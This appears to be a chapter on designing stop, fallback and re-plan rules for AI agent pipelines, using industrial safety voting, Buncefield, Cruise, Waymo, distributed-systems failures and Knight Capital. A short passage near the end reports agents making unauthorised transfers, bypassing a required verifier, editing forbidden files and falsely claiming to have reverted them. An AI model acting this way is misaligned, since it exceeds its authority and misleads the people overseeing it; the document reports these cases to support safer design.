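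This example applies the formulas to invented but fairly ordinary figures. Each level sensor has a hidden dangerous failure once in 50 years and a false alarm once in 10 years. The plant tests the sensors every year and repairs a faulty one in a day. The table first shows the results if all failures are independent, then if 10% of them affect every sensor at once.

| Arrangement | Missed trips, independent | Missed trips, 10% shared | Spurious trips, independent | Spurious trips, 10% shared |
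|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| 1oo2 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 880 | Every 5 years | Every 5 years |
| 2oo2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | Every 18,000 years | Every 100 years |
| 2oo3 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 710 | Every 6,000 years | Every 100 years |

Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting is attractive because it misses fewer real hazards and causes fewer false shutdowns than a single sensor. One-out-of-two (1oo2) voting misses fewer hazards but causes more false shutdowns, while two-out-of-two (2oo2) voting does the reverse.

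The columns with shared failures, which engineers call *common-cause failures*, are more realistic. The same technician might miscalibrate all the sensors, or the same dirt might block them. If a fraction $\beta$ of the dangerous failures are shared, they add about $\beta P_{1oo1}$ to the missed trips for 1oo2 and 2oo3. In the example this is 1 in 1,000, several times the 1oo2 figure for independent failures. Adding a fourth or fifth identical sensor wouldn't remove this added risk. Shared false alarms affect spurious trips even more, reducing the time between them from 6,000 years to about 100.

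The calculation is therefore sensitive to $\beta$, which is hard to estimate from theory. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived values for the petroleum industry from operating experience, with checklists for each type of equipment.

### When one of three sensors has failed

If a plant detects that one of its three sensors is dead, it can keep running, but it has to change how it counts votes. It can count the dead sensor as a vote to trip, so that one more vote from either working sensor shuts the plant down (1oo2), or it can ignore the dead sensor and shut down only if both working sensors vote to trip (2oo2).

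With the figures above and 10% of failures shared between sensors, the first choice (1oo2) misses about 1 trip in 880 and the second misses about 1 in 50, which is worse than having only one sensor. The second avoids spurious trips, but a repair takes a day, and 1oo2 has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a spurious trip in that time. For a short repair, 1oo2 is clearly better unless a shutdown is extraordinarily expensive.

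If the spare part takes three months to arrive, the chance of a spurious trip rises to about 5%. A plant manager who faces a very costly shutdown might then prefer 2oo2, with someone checking the tank level by hand. IEC 61511 allows a plant to run with a known dangerous fault if other measures keep it safe. Otherwise, the plant must move to a safe state. Under the standard, the plant should also set a maximum repair time. Calculations based on a three-month repair don't apply if the temporary arrangement lasts for a year.

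### Buncefield

In December 2005, a fuel tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The best account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, the British safety and environmental regulators who jointly investigated the accident.

Tank 912 had a gauge that displayed the fuel level in the control room and set off three alarms as the level rose. It also had an independent switch meant to close the valves automatically if the level went too high. At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December, the gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in. The displayed level stayed below all three alarm points, so none sounded. The switch didn't work either, and at 5:37 a.m. petrol began to spill from the roof.

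More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after 6 a.m., probably because of a spark from the firefighting water pump. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The supplier hadn't explained this, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After each periodic test, the lever could stay in or fall into the position that disabled the switch. The formula for missed trips assumes that a test finds hidden failures and leaves the sensor in working order. At Buncefield the test could cause the failure, so testing more often would not have helped.

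The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They recorded only some of these faults, and none in the electronic defect log. The operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. Freeing it was reasonable each time, but doing so hid a pattern of faults that should have taken the tank out of service.

Having two protections also made a fault in either one seem less urgent, even though each fault left the site more dependent on the other protection. Staff had begun using the gauge's alarms, which were meant to warn of trouble, as a routine signal to stop filling. In April 2004 staff had learned that an earlier switch on the same tank was dead, but the site kept using the tank for almost three months before fitting a new one. It used another busy petrol tank without a working switch for at least nine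 months.

Checking whether the level rose as fuel flowed in might have caught the stuck gauge. If it doesn't rise, something is wrong, whatever the level is. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauging system could compare the intended movement of fuel with the measured movement and raise an alarm, but nobody had set up this function correctly for Tank 912 that night. The count identity that Dip and colleagues tested works similarly.

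### The Cruise collision

Nothing triggered a stop at Buncefield. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped but then made things worse by moving again to reach a safer place.

A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit and ran over her. Koopman reconstructed the timing from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

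Cruise's software was supposed to choose between pulling over and staying still according to the type of collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software wrongly classified this one as a side collision, for which pulling over was the normal response. Cruise later reported that a mapping error had contributed. The software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, where pulling over had little purpose.

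The investigators found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense. Moving out of traffic after a collision is a good rule for most minor bumps, but it failed here because the car's model of its surroundings was wrong. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved until the position of every nearby pedestrian was clear, and that a short wait for remote staff would have been justified. Those staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

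The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because it entered a degraded mode. The pedestrian's body was resisting the movement, which made one of the wheels spin. The software treated this as a fault and brought the car gradually to a stop, though it had still not detected that anyone was underneath. Without the fault response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A crude check on whether the wheels were behaving normally did more good than the detailed model of the scene, which is some support for putting simple checks in an agent's harness.

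Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The updated software would have kept the car still.

### The San Francisco power cut

Koopman suspects that Cruise hurried to clear the road partly because robotaxis had earlier been criticized for stopping and blocking traffic. Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic on a much larger scale.

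On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than the remote staff could answer them, so some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

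Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator gives the fullest figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on autonomously. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. The backlog became noticeable at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. The company stresses that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, which is plausible given the conditions that day.

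Stopping did harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were there. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

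Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car at a single dark signal. Waymo introduced it early in its service, and it had worked in smaller outages. A small remote team could handle the requests as long as they arrived roughly independently. A city-wide power cut is a common-cause failure, and this one led the whole fleet to ask the same team for confirmation at once. Some of the stalled cars then blocked other robotaxis, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted. Any plan that treats each car separately will miss this kind of failure.

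Waymo's remedies include an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests. The second remedy makes the cars less cautious. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they can handle this, although Waymo hasn't published how many involved remote help.

The Cruise case suggests that a car should wait for a person, and the Waymo case suggests that it shouldn't, because the two situations differed in what the car could know and how much harm a wait would do. The Cruise car had just hit something that it could no longer track, and waiting a few seconds would have done almost no harm. The Waymo cars faced a familiar situation, and they waited for minutes on streets that ambulances needed.

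### What an agent's operator can borrow

Stopping does not always leave a job in a safe state, so the most useful habit is to check at each stage whether one exists. The invoice pipeline can stop safely just before it requests a payment, but not between the bank's transfer and the entry in the ledger. A stopping rule that ignores this difference could repeat Cruise's mistake of applying a usually sensible response at the wrong time. The operator should also be wary of "safe" actions that change something, such as cancelling every payment in progress. When the harness can't determine what has happened, it should generally do nothing except call the clerk, rather than attempt an automatic clean-up.

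A degraded mode needs a defined end. Cars have one by design, and the tanks at Buncefield show the danger of running without one. The operator could let the weaker extractor run until the end of the day and then have the harness halt. A limit on the number of invoices or the total amount paid may be better, because the possible loss grows with the payments rather than the hours.

Any restriction should also be visible. UN Regulation 157 requires a car to show the driver a failure. At Buncefield, the supervisors worked around failures so smoothly that their manager never found out how bad the problem was. If the harness lowers the largest amount the agent may pay without approval, the clerk should see the new limit and the reason for it. The harness should also log each workaround, including successful retries, because 14 small recoveries may be the only warning of a serious fault.

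Finally, the operator has to account for the harm of stopping, including when many pipelines stop at once. If the provider swaps a model, every pipeline that uses it is affected. If that puts 600 invoices on hold and the clerk can review 30 an hour, the last supplier waits for 20 working hours. By then the clerk may well be approving payments without reading them, in which case the halt will have achieved very little. The design has to cover how many people can respond, as Waymo found, and the order in which they deal with the queue.

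### Where the comparison breaks down

A car travelling at 130 km/h needs 160 metres to stop after the decision to do so, while an agent between two steps can stop by not taking the next one. Halting therefore causes fewer problems for most agents than for most machines, so operators can do it more readily. The exceptions are agents that control something physical, such as the desalination plants in *The Law of Stop*, and agents that are halfway through a transaction.

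The arithmetic of voting transfers much less well to agent pipelines. It needs a failure rate, which engineers can estimate for a level sensor because thousands of nearly identical ones have run for years under similar conditions. An operator can measure an agent's error rate by replaying old batches, but that rate applies only to one version of the language model and one mix of invoices.

The plant also uses its figures for rare events. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, recommend using the average probability of a missed trip for safety functions that the plant needs less than once a year. An overfill switch is one of these, but a check on payments has to work on every invoice. A check that misses 1 bad record in 100 will still let some through if the extractor produces thousands of bad records.

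An operator also cannot rely only on a majority vote among three models. Three copies of the same extractor would probably make many of the same mistakes, and different models may share some too, because some invoices are themselves ambiguous. If three extractors each misread 2% of invoices, and half of those errors are common to all three, the majority would still be wrong on about 1%, so the two extra models would only halve the error rate. Checking an independent source, such as the purchase order or the supplier's statement, is likely to help more than another reading of the same PDF.

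The biggest difference between plants and agent pipelines is whether anyone knows that something has failed. A plant can move from 2oo3 to 1oo2 because a diagnostic has shown staff which sensor is dead. When a pipeline downgrades silently, nobody knows there is anything to reconfigure. The pipeline is then closer to Tank 912, where the display looked normal while the level kept rising.

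## Why distributed systems often fail fast instead of falling back

Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network, have long dealt with faults like the stuck gauge at Buncefield. They find it easier to handle a computer that stops than one that keeps sending wrong data. An agent pipeline that calls rented models over the internet is a distributed system, so it can use many of their methods, though some don't work when the unreliable part is a language model.

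### Parts that work correctly or stop

Schlichting and Schneider's *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983) described an ideal processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. A year later, Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* gave this *fail-stop* processor three properties: it halts instead of making an erroneous change that might be visible to other processors, other processors can detect that it has halted, and part of its memory, called stable storage, survives so that another processor can read it and continue the task. An agent pipeline that halts properly works in much the same way.

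Real processors don't have these properties, so Schneider showed how to approximate them by running one program on several machines. To withstand $k$ failures, the design needs $k+1$ copies of the program and $2k+1$ copies of the storage. When $k=1$, two machines run the program and three store its data. When the program saves a result, both machines must send the same request. If the requests differ or one is missing, at least one machine has failed, and the storage machines halt both. With three copies of the storage, a correct majority remains if one copy fails. The guarantee no longer holds if more than $k$ machines fail, and no finite amount of hardware can remove that limit.

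Jim Gray applied a similar idea to software at Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) distinguishes availability, doing the right thing within the required time, from reliability, not doing the wrong thing. A *fail-fast* module checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. If it finds an error, it signals the failure and stops. Another module then takes over, ideally within seconds, so users notice a short delay at most.

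If modules stop when they fail, two are enough, because the one still running is presumably right. If modules could also keep running and return wrong answers, comparing two would show only that they differed, and the system would need a third to decide between them. The approach worked well for hardware. Many of Tandem's customers kept their data on pairs of discs, and Gray counted only 19 failures of a whole pair in over 100 million hours of disc operation. Failing fast could keep the whole system available, provided that a working replacement was ready.

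### Parts that degrade while their monitors report health

A *gray failure*, the kind that Wu's personal assistant seemed to have, is much harder to spot. In *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) argue from experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud that major breakdowns tend to come from such faults, because a cloud system can repair only what it detects. The key feature is *differential observability*: a fault can affect applications without triggering the system's own failure detectors.

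AWS's *Gray failures* gives the example of three applications that use the same service, with average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The service's monitor reacts if the overall average passes 60. If the first application's average rises to 70 milliseconds, that 40% slowdown may be enough to make its requests time out, but the overall average is still just under 60, so the monitor reports a healthy service.

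A provider that tracks average quality across all its customers could miss a downgrade in the same way if it mainly affects scanned invoices, so the operator needs its own measurements. According to AWS, many customers are content to wait for most gray failures to pass. That is reasonable if the only effect is slower service, but it is a poor choice for the invoice pipeline because incorrect payments remain incorrect after the fault ends.

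Hardware can degrade like this too. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports, from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories, of hardware that kept working but became much slower. In one case, a network card dropped from 1 gigabit per second to 1 kilobit per second and slowed down a cluster of 100 machines. Jobs that needed the slow machine kept their slots on healthy machines until there were none left for new jobs. The disruption would probably have been smaller if the card had stopped working entirely.

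Engineers took days, weeks or months to find the faulty part in 52% of the cases, and found it within minutes in only 1%. These figures probably exaggerate the typical delay, since engineers reported the incidents they remembered best. Retries and automatic error correction often hid the fault. That does no harm while errors are rare, but frequent repairs slow the machine down. Gunawi and colleagues want devices to report frequent repairs instead of masking them.

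Comparing parts with one another did not always help either. Some data-processing software looks for a task that is slower than the others and starts a second copy elsewhere. But if one machine is slow to supply data to every task, all the tasks are equally slow and none stands out. A checking model that compares each invoice record with the extractor's earlier ones would likewise miss a mistake that the extractor always makes.

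### The argument against fallback

Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon, argues in an article for AWS that when part of a system fails visibly, relying on a second way of doing its job is usually a mistake. He distinguishes *failover*, which repeats the operation on another copy of the same component, from *fallback*, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result. For an agent, sending a request to another server that runs the same model is failover, and sending it to a different model is fallback. Amazon almost never uses fallback for critical failures, in which a service can't produce a useful result.

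Gabrielson starts with a program on a single machine that fails to get the memory it requests. Most programs crash when this happens, but a careful programmer might add a fallback that uses slower disc storage as memory. A test can make the memory request fail, but in real use it would probably fail because the whole machine was short of memory, which is much harder to reproduce. The fallback can also fail. If it works, it slows the program down on a machine that is already short of memory, where other programs may be competing for the same disc. Because the fallback rarely runs, a bug in it could stay hidden for years, by which time its author may have forgotten how it works.

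These problems get worse in a distributed system, where a realistic test may require several machines to fail at once. Gabrielson also asks why the program doesn't use the fallback all the time if it is good enough for an emergency. The fallback usually has some disadvantage, and an emergency is a bad time to accept it.

He illustrates this with an outage on Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The site had begun to show delivery speeds for every product. The speeds were in a database that couldn't handle the site's traffic, so each web server had a cache, a local store of answers. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The web servers were stuck waiting for it, so the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses depended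 on the same database, so they stopped work worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery speeds for a while.

The article relies on experience rather than measurements, and fallbacks that worked would have been less memorable. The 2001 outage also involved overload, which is only one way a fallback to a weaker model can fail. But the rest of the argument applies well to agents. Testing a replacement model on fresh invoices does not reproduce a handoff halfway through a batch, and the model's mistakes may go unnoticed until suppliers complain.

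Gabrielson's first alternative is to spend the effort on making the main method more reliable. Another is to return the error to whoever made the request and let them retry. A third is to fetch what a system needs ahead of time. Amazon sends its rented servers login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers can keep using them if the system that delivers them briefly fails. An invoice pipeline could similarly extract the next day's invoices in advance, while its preferred model is available.

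If a second method is essential, Gabrielson recommends running it all the time and treating its answers as equally valid, for example by choosing at random between the two. He considers this failover because the second method is no longer reserved for emergencies. For invoices, the backup extractor would read a random share every day, and the harness would use its records for real payments. An operator that wouldn't accept this on a normal day should question trusting the same model with a whole batch during an outage. Avoiding late-payment charges might justify it, but the operator would be knowingly accepting more errors and could at least limit the amounts paid this way.

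### When a reduced service is the better choice

AWS's general design guidance seems to recommend the opposite of failing fast. It advises engineers to turn hard dependencies into soft ones, so that a component can keep working when a dependency fails, for example by serving slightly old data, alternative data or no data. But it also warns against fallback in general, and says that any path used after a failure needs testing and should be much simpler than the normal one.

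The two pieces of advice mostly concern different parts of a system. A shop can work without product recommendations, and customers won't mistake an empty space for a recommendation. Amazon could have left out delivery speeds in 2001 for the same reasons. Gabrielson is mainly concerned with parts the service needs to be useful, so if one fails, something else has to do its work.

In the invoice pipeline, a model that suggests an expense category could be a soft dependency. If it fails, the harness leaves the category blank and the clerk fills it in later. Leaving the amount blank is also safer than using a worse guess, because a blank amount stops the payment and a guess lets it go ahead.

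The harness could also hold invoices until the original extractor is working again, much as AWS suggests queuing database writes while the database is unavailable. This delays the results but doesn't make them less accurate. AWS also recommends default values for when a component can't reach its stored settings, as long as engineers keep those values up to date. For an agent that makes payments, a default spending limit of zero is safe, but last year's limit may not be.

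Graceful degradation works well if people can see that something is missing, or if the result is late but still correct. Failing fast is better if the substitute looks the same as the real result and an irreversible action depends on it. A qualified fallback that the operator uses every day falls between these cases, because the operator knows roughly how often it goes wrong.

### How retries keep an outage going

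Even retrying a failed request can do harm. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A brief fault makes requests fail, and each client makes up to three attempts, so the load rises to as much as 2,400 requests a second. Requests queue for so long that clients give up and send new ones before the service answers, which leaves it fully occupied producing responses nobody will use. Because clients keep retrying, the load stays high after the original fault has gone.

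An outage that outlasts its trigger in this way is a *metastable failure*. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) offers a common framework for these failures and treats the feedback loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same failure (quoted in Brooker, 2021). Huang (2022) reports that a search of over 600 public incident reports found only 21 metastable failures, but they most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and retries sustained more than half of them.

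The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts or the total time spent on them. The limit has to cover the whole pipeline because attempts multiply. If the harness, the gateway and the provider's client software each try three times, one request can lead to 27 attempts. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* also recommends *exponential backoff*, which lengthens the wait after each failure, and *jitter*, a random addition to the wait that stops clients from all retrying at once. It recommends retries for calls that are safe to repeat. A payment is safe to repeat only if the payment service can recognise duplicates.

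The overloaded service can protect itself by *load shedding*, which means immediately rejecting requests it has no room for. In the example, it would reject 1,400 of the 2,400 requests each second and answer the other 1,000 in time. The clients it answers would have no reason to retry, so the load would soon fall below the limit.

A *circuit breaker* runs on the client and protects the service. It counts failed calls, stops sending requests if too many fail, and occasionally lets one through to check whether the service has recovered. An ordinary circuit breaker would not react to a weaker extractor, because the calls still succeed. But the operator could have it count records that fail an arithmetic check, or responses from an unexpected model, and block the payment tool when there are too many. The trial requests should then be test invoices with known answers.

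Pandey and Singh ran into a retry storm while building ContinuityBench, their test of whether a replacement model remembers a conversation. They switched 100 conversations to a backup at the same time. One backup was a free version of Google's Gemini with a limit of 15 requests a minute, so it accepted a few and rejected the rest. The rejected requests were all sent again exactly two seconds later, which could amount to 3,000 requests a minute. The limit never reset, and the test software eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

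They then changed the delays to about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, each with up to a second of jitter, and the crashes stopped. They call this change necessary and sufficient, but the successful runs also used Anthropic's Claude instead of Gemini as the backup. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take almost seven minutes, while the five delays total about 36 seconds at most. Backoff would have eased the retry storm, but most of the conversations would still have run out of retries. An operator has to queue such requests or halt them.

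A company with many pipelines can cause the same rush if they all switch models at once. AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* compares this to a neighbourhood that loses its internet connection, so everyone switches to the mobile network and slows it down. It recommends varying the threshold at which each server changes mode, although this makes bugs harder to reproduce. The operator could add a random delay before each pipeline switches to a backup model. The operator should not delay the block on payments, which puts no load on the backup and is most useful immediately.

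### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the American stockbroker Knight Capital made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, costing the company over $460 million. The system, which had no language model, was running two versions of its software at once. The fullest account is the 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

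Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. In late July, staff installed new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function.

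The new software reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven servers handled the signal correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Staff had a chance to catch the problem earlier. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The router also never received another part of the order system's record that the customers' orders were complete.

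Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, so engineers looked for the fault while it kept trading. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers. This made matters worse, because those servers then started Power Peg too. The engineers had fallen back to software that nobody had tested for years, which is what Gabrielson warns against.

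An early halt would still have left Knight with some unwanted shares. But Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran, so a rough automatic limit would have been far better than a precise diagnosis half an hour later. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular bug. The invoice harness could similarly block payments if their total exceeds what the company has approved for the batch. The SEC also criticised Knight for fixing earlier mistakes too narrowly. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. It fixed that problem without broadly considering how its other systems might send wrong orders.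 The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was much smaller than the trading loss.

### What language models add

A weaker extractor doesn't fail visibly, because its records pass any format check. Pandey and Singh describe an 11-second outage during which every health check passed, although the replacement model had received none of the conversation.

The operator can still build something close to a fail-fast module by treating the extractor and the harness's checks as a single unit. The unit releases a record only if the figures add up and match the purchase order, and otherwise returns an error. The rest of the pipeline then never receives an unchecked record, whichever model wrote it. But the checks have to test the content, and any mistake they can't detect will still get through.

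Schneider's method of comparing copies is harder to apply to AI agents. Working copies of an ordinary program give the same output for the same input, so a difference proves that something has failed. Two language models can write different plans that are both sound, and even a single model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses words partly at random. A harness that halted at every difference would rarely finish a batch. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the output is correct, since both models may make the same mistake.

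Comparing outputs still works where there is only one right answer. Two extractors should return the same amount, currency and due date. If they don't, at least one is wrong, and the harness can hold the payment. For plans, the harness would do better to check what each plan would do, such as whether it pays each invoice exactly once.

Retries also need more care with agents. Gray conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software are transient, so an operation that fails once will usually succeed the next time. But a model may misread a difficult invoice repeatedly. Retrying until a record passes the checks also gives the model more chances to produce an error that they can't detect.

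Suppose a model reads a badly scanned invoice correctly 20% of the time, and the check accepts every correct amount but also 1 in 10 wrong ones. With one attempt, the harness has a 20% chance of accepting the correct amount and an 8% chance of accepting a wrong one. With up to three independent attempts, those chances rise to 45% and 18%. Retries may therefore be worthwhile if a person reviews the record before payment. If the harness pays automatically, it should send the invoice to the clerk after the first failed check and keep automatic retries for rate limits and timeouts.

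## Choosing whether to stop, continue or re-plan

A clerk can deal with one badly read invoice. When a provider swaps a model, the operator has to decide about everything left in the job, perhaps only seconds before the next payment. That leaves no time for a discussion, so the operator should write the decision procedure beforehand and have the harness follow it. The harness goes through these questions when it detects the change, and again before each irreversible action while the replacement is in use:

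1. Is the next action irreversible?
2. Did the lost model serve as a check on other models?
3. Is the replacement qualified for this task?
4. Can the harness reconstruct the state of the task?
5. Will an independent check catch errors before they take effect?
6. Is there a safe place to stop, and what would the delay cost?

Staff can record in advance which tools are irreversible, which models check others and which replacements they have tested, so the harness can look them up immediately. The state of the task and the consequences of delay depend on when the swap happens.

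### What the harness needs to know

If the next action is reversible, such as reading another PDF, the replacement can usually take it while the harness works through the other questions. The operator also has to consider what each action leads to. Changing a supplier's bank details is a database edit that takes seconds to undo, but undoing it won't recover a payment that has already gone to the wrong account.

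An action can also become irreversible because nobody notices it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer could have deleted it at any time, but discovered it six months later through a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. It seems wise to treat any action that starts a recurring charge as irreversible unless the harness also sets an end date.

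The question about checks matters because losing a checking model can look harmless. If the provider downgrades the checker in the invoice pipeline, the extractor's records are as good as before, but more of its ordinary mistakes get through. The agent may not stop on its own when a check disappears. In one *AGENTABSTAIN* test (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 used a different tool to get around a required verifier.

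A replacement is qualified if it has passed a handoff regression test on the company's own invoices, using the same history it would receive in live use. A high score on a public benchmark doesn't qualify it. The qualification should lapse when the provider updates the replacement or when the company starts receiving a new kind of invoice.

The harness should reconstruct the state of the task from the bank's list of payments, the ledger and its own log, not from the agent's account alone. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have reverted the change. A replacement agent given such a claim would start with false information about the system.

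An independent check has to run before the payment, be able to block it, and use evidence that the extractor didn't produce, such as the purchase order. Blocking matters because most agents still reported a wrong count when Dip and colleagues' harness only warned them about it.

The harm from a delay depends on how long the halt will last, which the operator often doesn't know. Holding an invoice overnight may do no harm, but Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June 2026, long enough for many invoices to fall overdue. A company that plans to wait for the original model therefore needs to set a date on which it will stop waiting.

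### When to halt whatever the averages say

Before an irreversible action, any one of these situations should force a halt, provided that the job has a safe place to stop:

- The harness can't establish what has already happened.
- The replacement isn't qualified, and no independent check can block its errors.
- The lost model was the only check on the action, and nothing qualified has taken its place.

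If the harness can't tell whether a payment went out, for example, asking a better model wouldn't help, because the answer is in the bank's records.

Some work can continue after a forced halt. Once someone has been told about the halt, the harness can start a reduced plan that staff wrote beforehand, as long as the plan contains no irreversible steps and doesn't depend on whatever is unknown.

An economist might object that any risk can be worth taking if avoiding it costs enough. The company already accepts some wrong payments, since even the original extractor makes mistakes. It wouldn't accept $10,000 in late charges to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100, but a rule that ignores the cost of halting could require that.

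In these situations the company can't estimate what continuing would cost, because it doesn't know how likely it is that the payment has already gone out, how often the replacement makes errors, or what share of those errors will get past the remaining checks. Any guess would probably come from a person who wants the batch finished, or from an agent whose training rewarded it for finishing. A halt gives the company time to find the missing number and use it in the estimate, so the rule doesn't treat a wrong payment as infinitely bad.

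Averages are also misleading when a loss could ruin the company. If each weekly batch had one chance in a thousand of doing so, the chance of ruin over ten years would be about 41%, however much the company saved in the other weeks. But the original model could cause the same loss, so this is a reason to cap the total the agent can pay whichever model is running.

The objection holds for small amounts. If the company is willing to write off a $30 mistake, it can exempt payments below $30 from the forced halt and limit how many the agent may make. The exemption is consistent with the definition of an irreversible action, which already depends on what the action would cost to undo. The objection is also much stronger if a delay would hurt people, and that case needs separate treatment.

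### A threshold for the remaining cases

If none of these situations applies, the operator can compare the cost of halting with the extra loss from using the replacement. Suppose $n$ steps remain and the model gets each one wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that every step goes right is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one error is $1-(1-p)^n$. If the checks catch a share $d$ of errors before they take effect, and an error that gets through costs $L$, the expected loss is

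$$\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)(1-d)L$$

This loss is not zero even with the original model. If the harness halts and the original model finishes the job later, the company pays the cost of halting, $H$, and still bears the original model's risk. The fair comparison is therefore between $H$ and the *difference* in expected loss. With $p_A$ for the original and $p_B$ for the replacement, the harness should continue if

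$$\left[(1-p_A)^n-(1-p_B)^n\right](1-d)L < H$$

If the clerk would finish the batch by hand instead, the clerk's error rate should replace $p_A$.

Suppose that 12 large invoices remain in the batch, and that reading and paying each one counts as a step. All figures are illustrative. The original extractor gets 0.5% of invoices wrong and the replacement gets 2% wrong. A wrong payment that gets through costs the company $40,000, including money it can't recover and the time spent trying. Halting costs $550, made up of $300 in late charges and five hours of the clerk's time at $50 an hour.

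The chance of at least one error in 12 invoices is about 5.8% with the original extractor and 21.5% with the replacement. This 15.7-percentage-point difference makes the extra loss about $6,276 before any checks. If the checks catch 80% of errors, $1,255 of this remains, which is more than $550, so the harness should halt. If they catch 95%, only $314 remains, and it should continue. The break-even catch rate is about 91%.

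Changing the checks can therefore change the decision, even if the two extractors stay the same. A company that wants fewer halts might do better to improve its purchase-order matching than to look for a better backup model.

The formula also applies when the checker gets worse. Suppose the original extractor stays in place, but a downgrade to the checking model cuts the catch rate from 95% to 60%. The expected loss rises by about $817, so the harness should halt. In this example, downgrading the checker is worse than downgrading the extractor and keeping a checker that catches 95% of errors, which is why the question about checks comes so early.

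The decision also depends on how many steps remain. With an 80% catch rate and the same $550 cost of halting, the harness should continue if four or fewer invoices remain and halt if five or more do. If the harness applies the formula to one invoice at a time, it compares an extra loss of only $120 with the $550 each time, so it will always continue and eventually pay all 12. To prevent this, $n$ has to count every step until the original model returns or a person reviews the work.

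### What a re-plan would cost

The company could also re-plan, so that the weaker extractor reads the remaining invoices and the harness holds each payment until the clerk has checked the record against its PDF.

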